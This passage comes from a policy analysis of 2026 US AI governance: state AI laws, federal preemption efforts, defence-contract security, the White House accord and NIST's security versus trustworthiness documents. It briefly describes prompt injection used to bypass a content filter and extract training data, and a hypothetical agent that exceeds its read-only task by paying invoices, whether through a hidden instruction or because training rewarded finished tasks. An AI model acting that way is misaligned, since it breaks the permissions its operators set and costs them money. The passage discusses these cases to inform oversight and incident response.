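In late November, the law was still due to take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). Only the attorney general can enforce it, and penalties can reach $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Enforcement may start slowly, because the attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objected that such a statement doesn't bind the office later (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments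 on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

A lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could also delay enforcement. Davis Wright Tremaine reported in May that a federal court had barred the attorney general from enforcing the old law or its replacement until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. The order also protects companies from later enforcement over anything they did in that period.

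#### Federal attempts to override state laws

By the end of November 2026, the federal government had tried several ways to override state AI laws, but Congress had not passed a statute overriding them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main ones. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, set up a task force to challenge state laws in court. The White House published proposals for legislation in March, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules implicitly override some state requirements.

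The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve general laws and rules for companies that use AI, so much of the Texas and Colorado acts would probably remain in force. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, now wants to let states keep any rules that protect people more than the bill does.

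### Defence contractors

The U.S. defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 may eventually turn AI security guidance into contract terms. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) directed the Department of Defense to create a security framework for the AI it acquires. The framework must cover data poisoning, tampering, theft, insider threats, staff training and continuous monitoring. The most capable AI systems would need protection similar to that of national security systems.

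Section 1513 directs the Department to draw on existing cybersecurity documents where feasible, "including the NIST Special Publication 800 series". It does not name SP 800-53 or the AI overlays. The series includes SP 800-53 and SP 800-218A, NIST's guide to secure AI development. The overlays are outside the series, but the wording allows the Department to use them later.

The framework must also extend existing programmes such as the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks whether defence contractors protect sensitive government information. At CMMC's second level, contractors must meet 110 requirements from SP 800-171, which NIST derived largely from the moderate baseline of SP 800-53, so they have already done some of the work that an AI overlay would assume is complete.

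Section 1513's requirements would apply to contractors only after the Department writes the framework and then amends its purchasing rules or takes similar action, as Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains. The Department must also weigh the security benefits against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. The requirements would cover contractors that develop, deploy, store or host the AI.

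The section is almost entirely about security. It mentions software for evaluating a system's trustworthiness only as something contractors must protect from theft and tampering. Elsewhere in the act, Congress told the Department to produce a broader framework for assessing AI models by June 2027. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), the framework must include standards for performance, testing procedures, security requirements and principles for ethical use.

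### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight for the most advanced models:

- internal controls on a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends)
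- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board

The accord is voluntary and creates no regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. In December the companies agreed that each would form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by December 31. They also agreed that by January 31, 2027, each would have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

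None of the dated commitments that Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* refers to a NIST document, and neither does Mascellino's account of the accord. Each company can apparently choose the criteria its auditor uses. SP 800-53 and its assessment procedures would suit a question such as who can copy a model's weights, but they would be little help in judging alignment, which would require other criteria. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

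### One supplier, two customers

Suppose a supplier offers the résumé-screening model as a cloud service to two customers, a federal agency that rates the system moderate-impact and a private employer in Texas. The supplier has not signed the accord.

| Customer | What the supplier must satisfy | Who checks | If it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal agency | FedRAMP's moderate baseline of SP 800-53 controls | An independent assessor, FedRAMP and the agency's authorising official | The agency refuses or withdraws authorisation |
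| Federal agency | Contract terms that help the agency meet OMB's memoranda, such as supplying test results | The agency's purchasing and AI staff | The agency may have to stop using the model, and could end the contract |
| Texas employer | The state's ban on intentional discrimination | The attorney general, during an investigation | 60 days to fix the problem, then civil penalties |
| Texas employer | Any security or fairness terms in the contract | The employer | The employer could cancel or sue, depending on the contract |

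The supplier doesn't have to show either customer that it follows the Cyber AI Profile, the overlays or the AI RMF unless a contract requires it. If the agency were part of the Department of Defense, the supplier might also need CMMC certification and would have to watch for the framework under Section 1513.

A false statement could cost the supplier far more than a failed assessment. Suppose it tells the agency that only two engineers can change the training pipeline, knowing that 40 people share the password. If it then bills the agency, the Justice Department could sue under the False Claims Act, which allows damages of three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. The law firm Freshfields reports a steady stream of settlements in 2025 between the department and companies that had accepted defence cybersecurity terms without doing enough to understand and meet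 them. If the supplier told the Texas employer the same thing, the employer would usually have to bring its own claim for fraud or breach of contract.

The two customers also have different reasons to ask about bias. The agency has to assess the model's effects on civil rights before using it, so it will probably want selection rates for different groups. The employer has no such duty under the Texas AI act, but employment law would make it wise to ask. The supplier could give both customers the same test results, but each would still need to check the model's results for its own applicants, who may differ from those in the test.

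If the Texas employer also does business in Colorado and uses the model to fill jobs there, from January the supplier must also give the employer documentation on the model's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data, and instructions for monitoring and human review. Much of this should already be in the records the supplier prepared for the agency.

The employer may benefit less from the supplier's security work. FedRAMP's threat-modelling requirement could lead the supplier to discover the no-show attack. But suppliers often run a separate version of a service for government customers. If this supplier fixes the problem only in that version, the Texas employer could still be using the vulnerable one, and no NIST document would require the supplier to mention the problem.

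## Do they split AI governance into a security track and a trustworthiness track?

The documents do divide AI governance between security and trustworthiness, but an organisation can still use them together, and the same NIST laboratory publishes both the AI RMF and the Cyber AI Profile. The clearest sign of a split is that between January 2025 and November 2026, NIST issued at least seven documents on AI security and apparently only one new document under the AI RMF, a concept note. NIST is also revising the AI RMF under White House instructions to remove certain subjects.

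### How separate are the texts?

The AI RMF refers readers to the CSF for security, but no row of the draft Cyber AI Profile refers them to the AI RMF.

Specialised documents are normal, and their narrower focus often makes them better. A restaurant also has separate fire and hygiene inspections, but it must have both. Most companies can choose which of NIST's AI documents to use, and a company that uses only the security documents may never ask whether its system treats people fairly.

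Other organisations have tried to cover security and trustworthiness together. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) puts both under the AI RMF, mainly for developers of the largest general-purpose models. Six of its eight authors worked on it at the AI Security Initiative, part of a cybersecurity centre at the University of California, Berkeley, so security specialists can evidently write an AI RMF profile.

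The Berkeley profile puts its advice on protecting model weights under Measure 2.7, the AI RMF's security subcategory. Under the profile, developers also use red teams to look for dangerous capabilities and security weaknesses, and they track risks they cannot yet measure, from data poisoning to badly specified objectives. They then check all the high-priority steps when deciding whether to proceed with a major stage of development or deployment, so a model that passed its security tests could still fail this check for another reason.

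Barrett and colleagues also list "correlated bias and discrimination" among the factors that could make harm severe or catastrophic, alongside help with weapons and loss of control over an AI system. The correlation matters because many organisations may use the same model. If 50 employers screen applicants with one biased model, all 50 may wrongly reject the same applicant.

The profile doesn't replace the security documents. A developer would still need something like SP 800-53 to decide who may copy the weights and how often to review that access. The profile also doesn't give all the guidance a company might need for a particular application, such as hiring.

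In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) combine AI security and safety in a new taxonomy. They object that many existing frameworks treat harmful content and attacks on AI separately, although attackers often combine the two. In their example, an attacker uses prompt injection to get past a content filter while also extracting proprietary training data. If a company's content moderators saw only the offensive output and its security team saw only the traffic, each might not realize that both were dealing with the same attack.

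This is a good argument for shared incident reports and joint testing, but a weaker one for a single framework, since two teams with separate documents can still share an alert. The Cisco taxonomy is also much more detailed about attackers than about unfairness. Its security side has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. Chang and colleagues define AI safety broadly, as helping AI systems behave "ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently, and in alignment with human values", but the safety side consists of 25 categories of harmful content and related concerns. It is hard to see where a biased hiring model would fit, because a low score for a qualified job applicant isn't offensive or toxic.

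The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks in the United States, has a framework for its examiners that divides the oversight of banks' AI into 16 components. Cybersecurity is one of them, alongside privacy, compliance, testing, human oversight and model risk management (OCC, 2026). None of the 16 headings mentions fairness, although compliance presumably includes the laws against discrimination in lending.

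The OCC's approach seems the most practical of the three for an organisation that already has specialist teams. It puts the subjects on one list without requiring the same team or method for all of them.

### Who writes the documents?

The Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), one of NIST's main research divisions, leads work on the AI RMF, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. The draft Cyber AI Profile states that it also comes from ITL. Different groups within the laboratory work on the two documents, but NIST's structure does not prevent them from linking the two.

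NIST also publishes security and trustworthiness work together. The AI RMF's online resource centre lists a draft on secure software development next to a report on a pilot of Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme for evaluating the effects of AI systems. NIST describes both as technical reports that support AI risk management. The 2025 edition of the attack taxonomy belonged to NIST's "Trustworthy and Responsible AI" series, so NIST was still publishing security research under the trustworthiness label. In November 2026 NIST announced the next edition as an "SI Report" instead, which probably reflects the federal renaming of AI more than a decision to move security elsewhere.

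The change outside ITL has been greater. The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute at NIST to study and test advanced AI. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said its evaluations would focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

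CAISI's name no longer includes "safety", and "security" was not added in its place. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI. Two concern security (deploying American AI securely and protecting it from adversaries). The other three are encouraging the use of AI in the US economy, helping American AI abroad, and tracking competition with China. The first of ITL's four focus areas was to transform how people measure the trustworthiness of AI systems.

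This evidence suggests that NIST still works on trustworthiness, but that CAISI doesn't include it among its priorities. This division would be sensible if the two bodies had similar influence, but CAISI seems to have better access to the most advanced models, through agreements with their developers that cover models before and after release. It also chairs a federal task force on AI and national security, whose members include the Department of Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy. The slides describe no similar task force on fairness or explainability.

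Some of this emphasis on security began before the AI Safety Institute was renamed CAISI. The institute set up the task force in November 2024, and NIST published its test of agent hijacking and its second draft on the misuse of powerful models in January 2025. The institute was never mainly a fairness programme, so not all of CAISI's security work replaced work on fairness.

The British government was more explicit. In February 2025 it renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

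#### Who implements them?

Inside a company, the split depends on who receives the documents. The security team will probably get the Cyber AI Profile, because the company may already use the CSF. The AI RMF has a less obvious recipient. It could go to lawyers, data scientists, a privacy officer or a committee, and each would probably concentrate on a different part of it.

Chang and colleagues cite Cisco research in which 33% of companies had a formal plan for managing the change as employees adopt AI, and 29% said they were fully equipped against AI threats. These figures suggest that many companies have work to do on security too, but they don't show whether the head of security, the legal department or nobody is responsible for a biased model.

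### What is happening to the AI RMF?

On July 23, 2025, the White House released *America's AI Action Plan*, which recommends more than 90 federal actions. One is for NIST to revise the AI RMF to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". This recommendation is in the plan's section on free speech, where the White House argues that government AI policy should not interfere with free expression.

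More than 16 months later, NIST does not appear to have published a revised draft. The March 2026 slides listed the revision as future work, and in the summer *AI RMF 1.0* still carried a notice that a new version was in progress. After the federal renaming, NIST kept the AI RMF on its main AI topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017), which it updated on September 30, 2026. The framework is still available, but anyone building a programme around it knows that parts will change.

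How much NIST changes will depend on how it interprets the instruction. A narrow revision would remove or rewrite passages that use the named terms. The clearest candidate is Govern 3, a category under which organisations prioritise "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" in managing AI risk. NIST might also change passages on related subjects, such as the executive summary's references to sustainability and "inequitable outcomes".

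A narrow revision could leave Measure 2.11 in place, because the instruction mentions neither fairness nor harmful bias. An employer following the framework would still have to evaluate whether its hiring model favoured one group, but it would lose some advice on who should take part in that evaluation. For example, a team whose members all write in their first language may not think to test an assistant on messages from people writing in a second language.

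A broader revision could treat fairness as part of diversity, equity and inclusion and remove it from the trustworthiness characteristics. That would make the split much more serious, because the security documents mostly cover bias that comes from tampering, later changes or poor test data. If NIST removed Measure 2.11, little in its main AI frameworks would lead an employer to look for bias that was in a model from the start, although employment law would still apply.

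NIST may also want to revise the Generative AI Profile to make it consistent with the AI RMF. The White House's instruction names only the framework, but two of the profile's twelve risks, information integrity and environmental impacts, are close to subjects that the White House wants removed from the framework. In Texas, a company's legal defence can depend on compliance with the latest version of the profile, so removing a risk could also reduce what a company has to do to qualify for that defence.

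Even if the eventual changes are small, the delay holds up the AI RMF references that NIST plans to add to the Cyber AI Profile.

The same White House plan also makes it hard to describe the change as simply a move from trustworthiness to security, because it directs NIST to evaluate advanced Chinese models for censorship and alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points. A model can repeat propaganda without being hacked, so the plan keeps a concern about content and reliability but treats it as a matter of competition with China.

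### What has NIST published since January 2025?

The table covers NIST's guidance, technical reports, drafts, outlines and concept notes on AI. It leaves out research articles, blog posts, workshop summaries and documents on secure software in general.

| Subject | Publications | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security | Cyber AI Profile concept paper (February 2025); attack taxonomy (March 24, 2025); overlay concept paper (August 14, 2025); draft Cyber AI Profile (December 16, 2025); overlay outline for predictive AI (January 2026); draft guide to using AI for CSF analysis (August 2026); draft of the next attack taxonomy (November 9, 2026) | 7 |
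| AI RMF | Concept note for a critical-infrastructure profile (April 7, 2026) | 1 |
| Evaluation, standards and wider risks | Second draft on misuse of powerful models (January 2025); draft on automated evaluations, report on statistical models for evaluations, and two outlines of proposed standards (all by March 2026); report on monitoring AI after deployment (March 2026); ARIA pilot report (by September 2026); joint guidance on AI incidents (October 2026); draft on technology risk in enterprises (October 22, 2026); draft on evaluating uplift (November 24, 2026) | 10 |

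These numbers are minimums because NIST has no complete list to count from. A search of its AI publications returned 286 entries, the latest from August 2026, but many are about other sciences. NIST's *Search Publications* includes papers on forecasting building fires and on predicting which small proteins might kill bacteria. It doesn't seem to include drafts such as the Cyber AI Profile.

Some of the classifications are debatable. According to Vance's *NIST Releases Draft AI Guide for CSF Analysis* (2026), the August 2026 guide is about using AI to analyse an organisation's security and prepare CSF profiles, so it isn't mainly about securing AI. The November draft on uplift, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced, concerns how to evaluate the difference AI makes to what people can do. That could help in judging the danger from hackers or the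 benefits to ordinary workers. A reader could also count the ARIA report and the two outlines as trustworthiness work, since they concern testing, documentation and effects on people, which would make the comparison seven to four.

Some of the difference since 2025 arises because NIST's security projects started later than its AI RMF work and are catching up. NIST published the AI RMF in January 2023, opened its resource centre that March and issued the Generative AI Profile in July 2024. A newly finished framework also needs fewer publications than two projects that are still producing concept papers and drafts.

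Catching up explains why NIST is publishing more on security. It doesn't explain why the AI RMF's largest known revision is about removing subjects, or why the only new AI RMF profile to reach even the concept stage is for critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems. That profile could be very useful, and its working title includes "Trustworthy AI". But it will probably focus on attacks and breakdowns, so it may not do much for people wrongly denied a job or a refund by a model.

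The White House's requests show a similar pattern. In its March slides, NIST quoted eleven of the plan's instructions. Only one concerned the AI RMF, and it was the instruction to remove references. Others called for evaluations of national-security risks and for standards for high-security AI data centres. For the data centres, NIST planned to hold a workshop, look for gaps in existing standards, and draft a basic standard with stronger optional protections. It also planned a security overlay drawing on SP 800-53 and the CSF, which would add to the AI overlays it has yet to finish.

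The figures are good evidence of which documents NIST has issued, but weaker evidence of how much work it is doing on each subject. They don't measure staff or spending, and the table counts a 98-page draft the same as a concept note. The slides give no budgets for the security projects, CAISI or the AI RMF. NIST could have a large team preparing the AI RMF revision and not have published any of it yet.

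### Is security taking over part of safety?

Many AI failures have no attacker. An assistant may give a customer the wrong deadline, a model may become less accurate as prices change, or an agent may delete a folder because it misunderstood its task. If security teams dealt only with attacks, all these failures would be the responsibility of the people who implement the AI RMF, but that division of work is now changing.

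In its March slides, NIST listed "Model Drift & Unexpected or Inaccurate Results" among the challenges the Cyber AI Profile should help organisations with. Drift is a gradual loss of performance that occurs when the world changes but the model isn't updated. It often happens without malicious intent, for example when customers ask about a new product that was not in the model's training data.

NIST's work on incidents goes further. Under the Action Plan, NIST is to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to include AI in the standards and practices of incident response teams. In slides for a May 2026 workshop, NIST proposed two categories of AI incident: attacks that compromise an AI system's security, and harm from misuse or malfunction. More than 400 people took part, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). One of the next steps is to update SP 800-61, its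 guide to cybersecurity incident response. A security team could then find advice on malfunctioning AI in a guide it already uses.

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA issued voluntary guidance that applies CSF references to AI agents acting outside their instructions.

Security teams have a practical reason to take on this work. Suppose an agent that should only read invoices starts paying them. The company would need to stop the agent, find out what it did, reverse the payments and reduce its access, much as it would if a thief had used the agent's account. Two separate teams would duplicate a lot of work, and might waste the first hour arguing over whether an outsider was involved.

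But the company also needs to find out why the agent paid the invoices. If a hidden instruction caused the payments, the security team can look for its source. If the agent had learned in training that finished tasks earn rewards, and treated an unpaid invoice as an unfinished task, resetting a password won't help, and someone has to understand how the developer trained and tested the model. NIST asked about possible gaps in existing security methods in a request for information on agent security, which drew about 400 responses.

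The next table compares the AI RMF's characteristics with the existing security documents and the newer work on incidents.

| AI RMF characteristic | What the security work covers | What it mostly leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid and reliable | Drift, bad data and unexpected results | Whether the system is suitable for its purpose |
| Safe | Stopping and investigating agents that go beyond their task | Harm from a system that does what its operator intended |
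| Secure and resilient | Most of it | Some ordinary changes in use, such as customers writing in a new language |
| Accountable and transparent | Responsibility for automated actions, and logs | Appeals by people whom a decision affects |
| Explainable and interpretable | Explainability in audits of defensive tools | Explaining a decision to the person it affects |
| Privacy-enhanced | Access, consent and the removal of identifying details | Some harmful uses of data by people with permission to see it |
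| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Some bias from changes or poor test data | Comparing results between groups and deciding what gap is acceptable |

Reliability and parts of safety are therefore entering the security track, while most of the work on fairness and explanations remains outside. Apart from any political reasons, this is probably because security controls work best when an organisation has already set a limit. If an agent has permission to spend $500 and spends $5,000, that can trigger an alarm. But a model that gives useful explanations to 70% of rejected applicants breaks no limit unless someone has decided that 70% is too low.

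Reasonable limits on unfairness can also conflict. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, 60 from the first group and 30 from the second are qualified, and a perfectly accurate model selects those 90. The selection rates are then 60% and 30%, and the employer could equalise them only by rejecting some qualified people or accepting some unqualified ones. Before accepting the original result, the employer should also ask whether its definition of "qualified" is fair. A security team has no special authority or training to make these choices.

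An incident procedure is also poorly suited to harm that builds up slowly. A security team responds to an event, such as a burst of logins or an unauthorised payment. A model that wrongly refuses three refunds a day may never cause such an event, even though it refuses more than a thousand in a year. NIST's second category might not help either, because a biased model that works as designed is not obviously a case of misuse or malfunction.

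### Can trustworthiness work use the security track?

The best practical argument for relying on security teams is that they already keep inventories, set deadlines for fixing problems, and produce evidence for assessors. Many also have a budget that managers are used to renewing. An AI ethics programme, by contrast, may have a well-written policy but no power to delay a product.

A company could use these habits without asking its security staff to become experts in fairness. Suppose it already requires a security test before every update to its email assistant. It could add a test of 500 refund questions in standard English and 500 similar questions from people writing in a second language. If accuracy were 94% for the first set and 81% for the second, the same release process could hold back the update. Customer-service staff and lawyers would choose the questions and the acceptable gap,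 and the security team would only check that the test was run.

This arrangement works only if someone outside security has the authority to set the limit. Without that person, the company may adopt only the tests its security team knows how to write. It would probably get better at stopping runaway agents and noticing drift, and its managers might reasonably believe they had AI risk under control. But the 13-point gap in the refund answers would remain, because nobody had asked for a test for it.

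Sending every AI problem to the company's security team would also be risky, because 200 complaints about clumsy wording could delay the investigation of one stolen password. The team needs a rule for passing cases on. For example, it could investigate any incident in which the assistant exceeded its permissions, and send complaints about wrong or unequal answers to the people responsible for refunds. Both groups would use the same incident log, so either could spot a case that belonged to the other.
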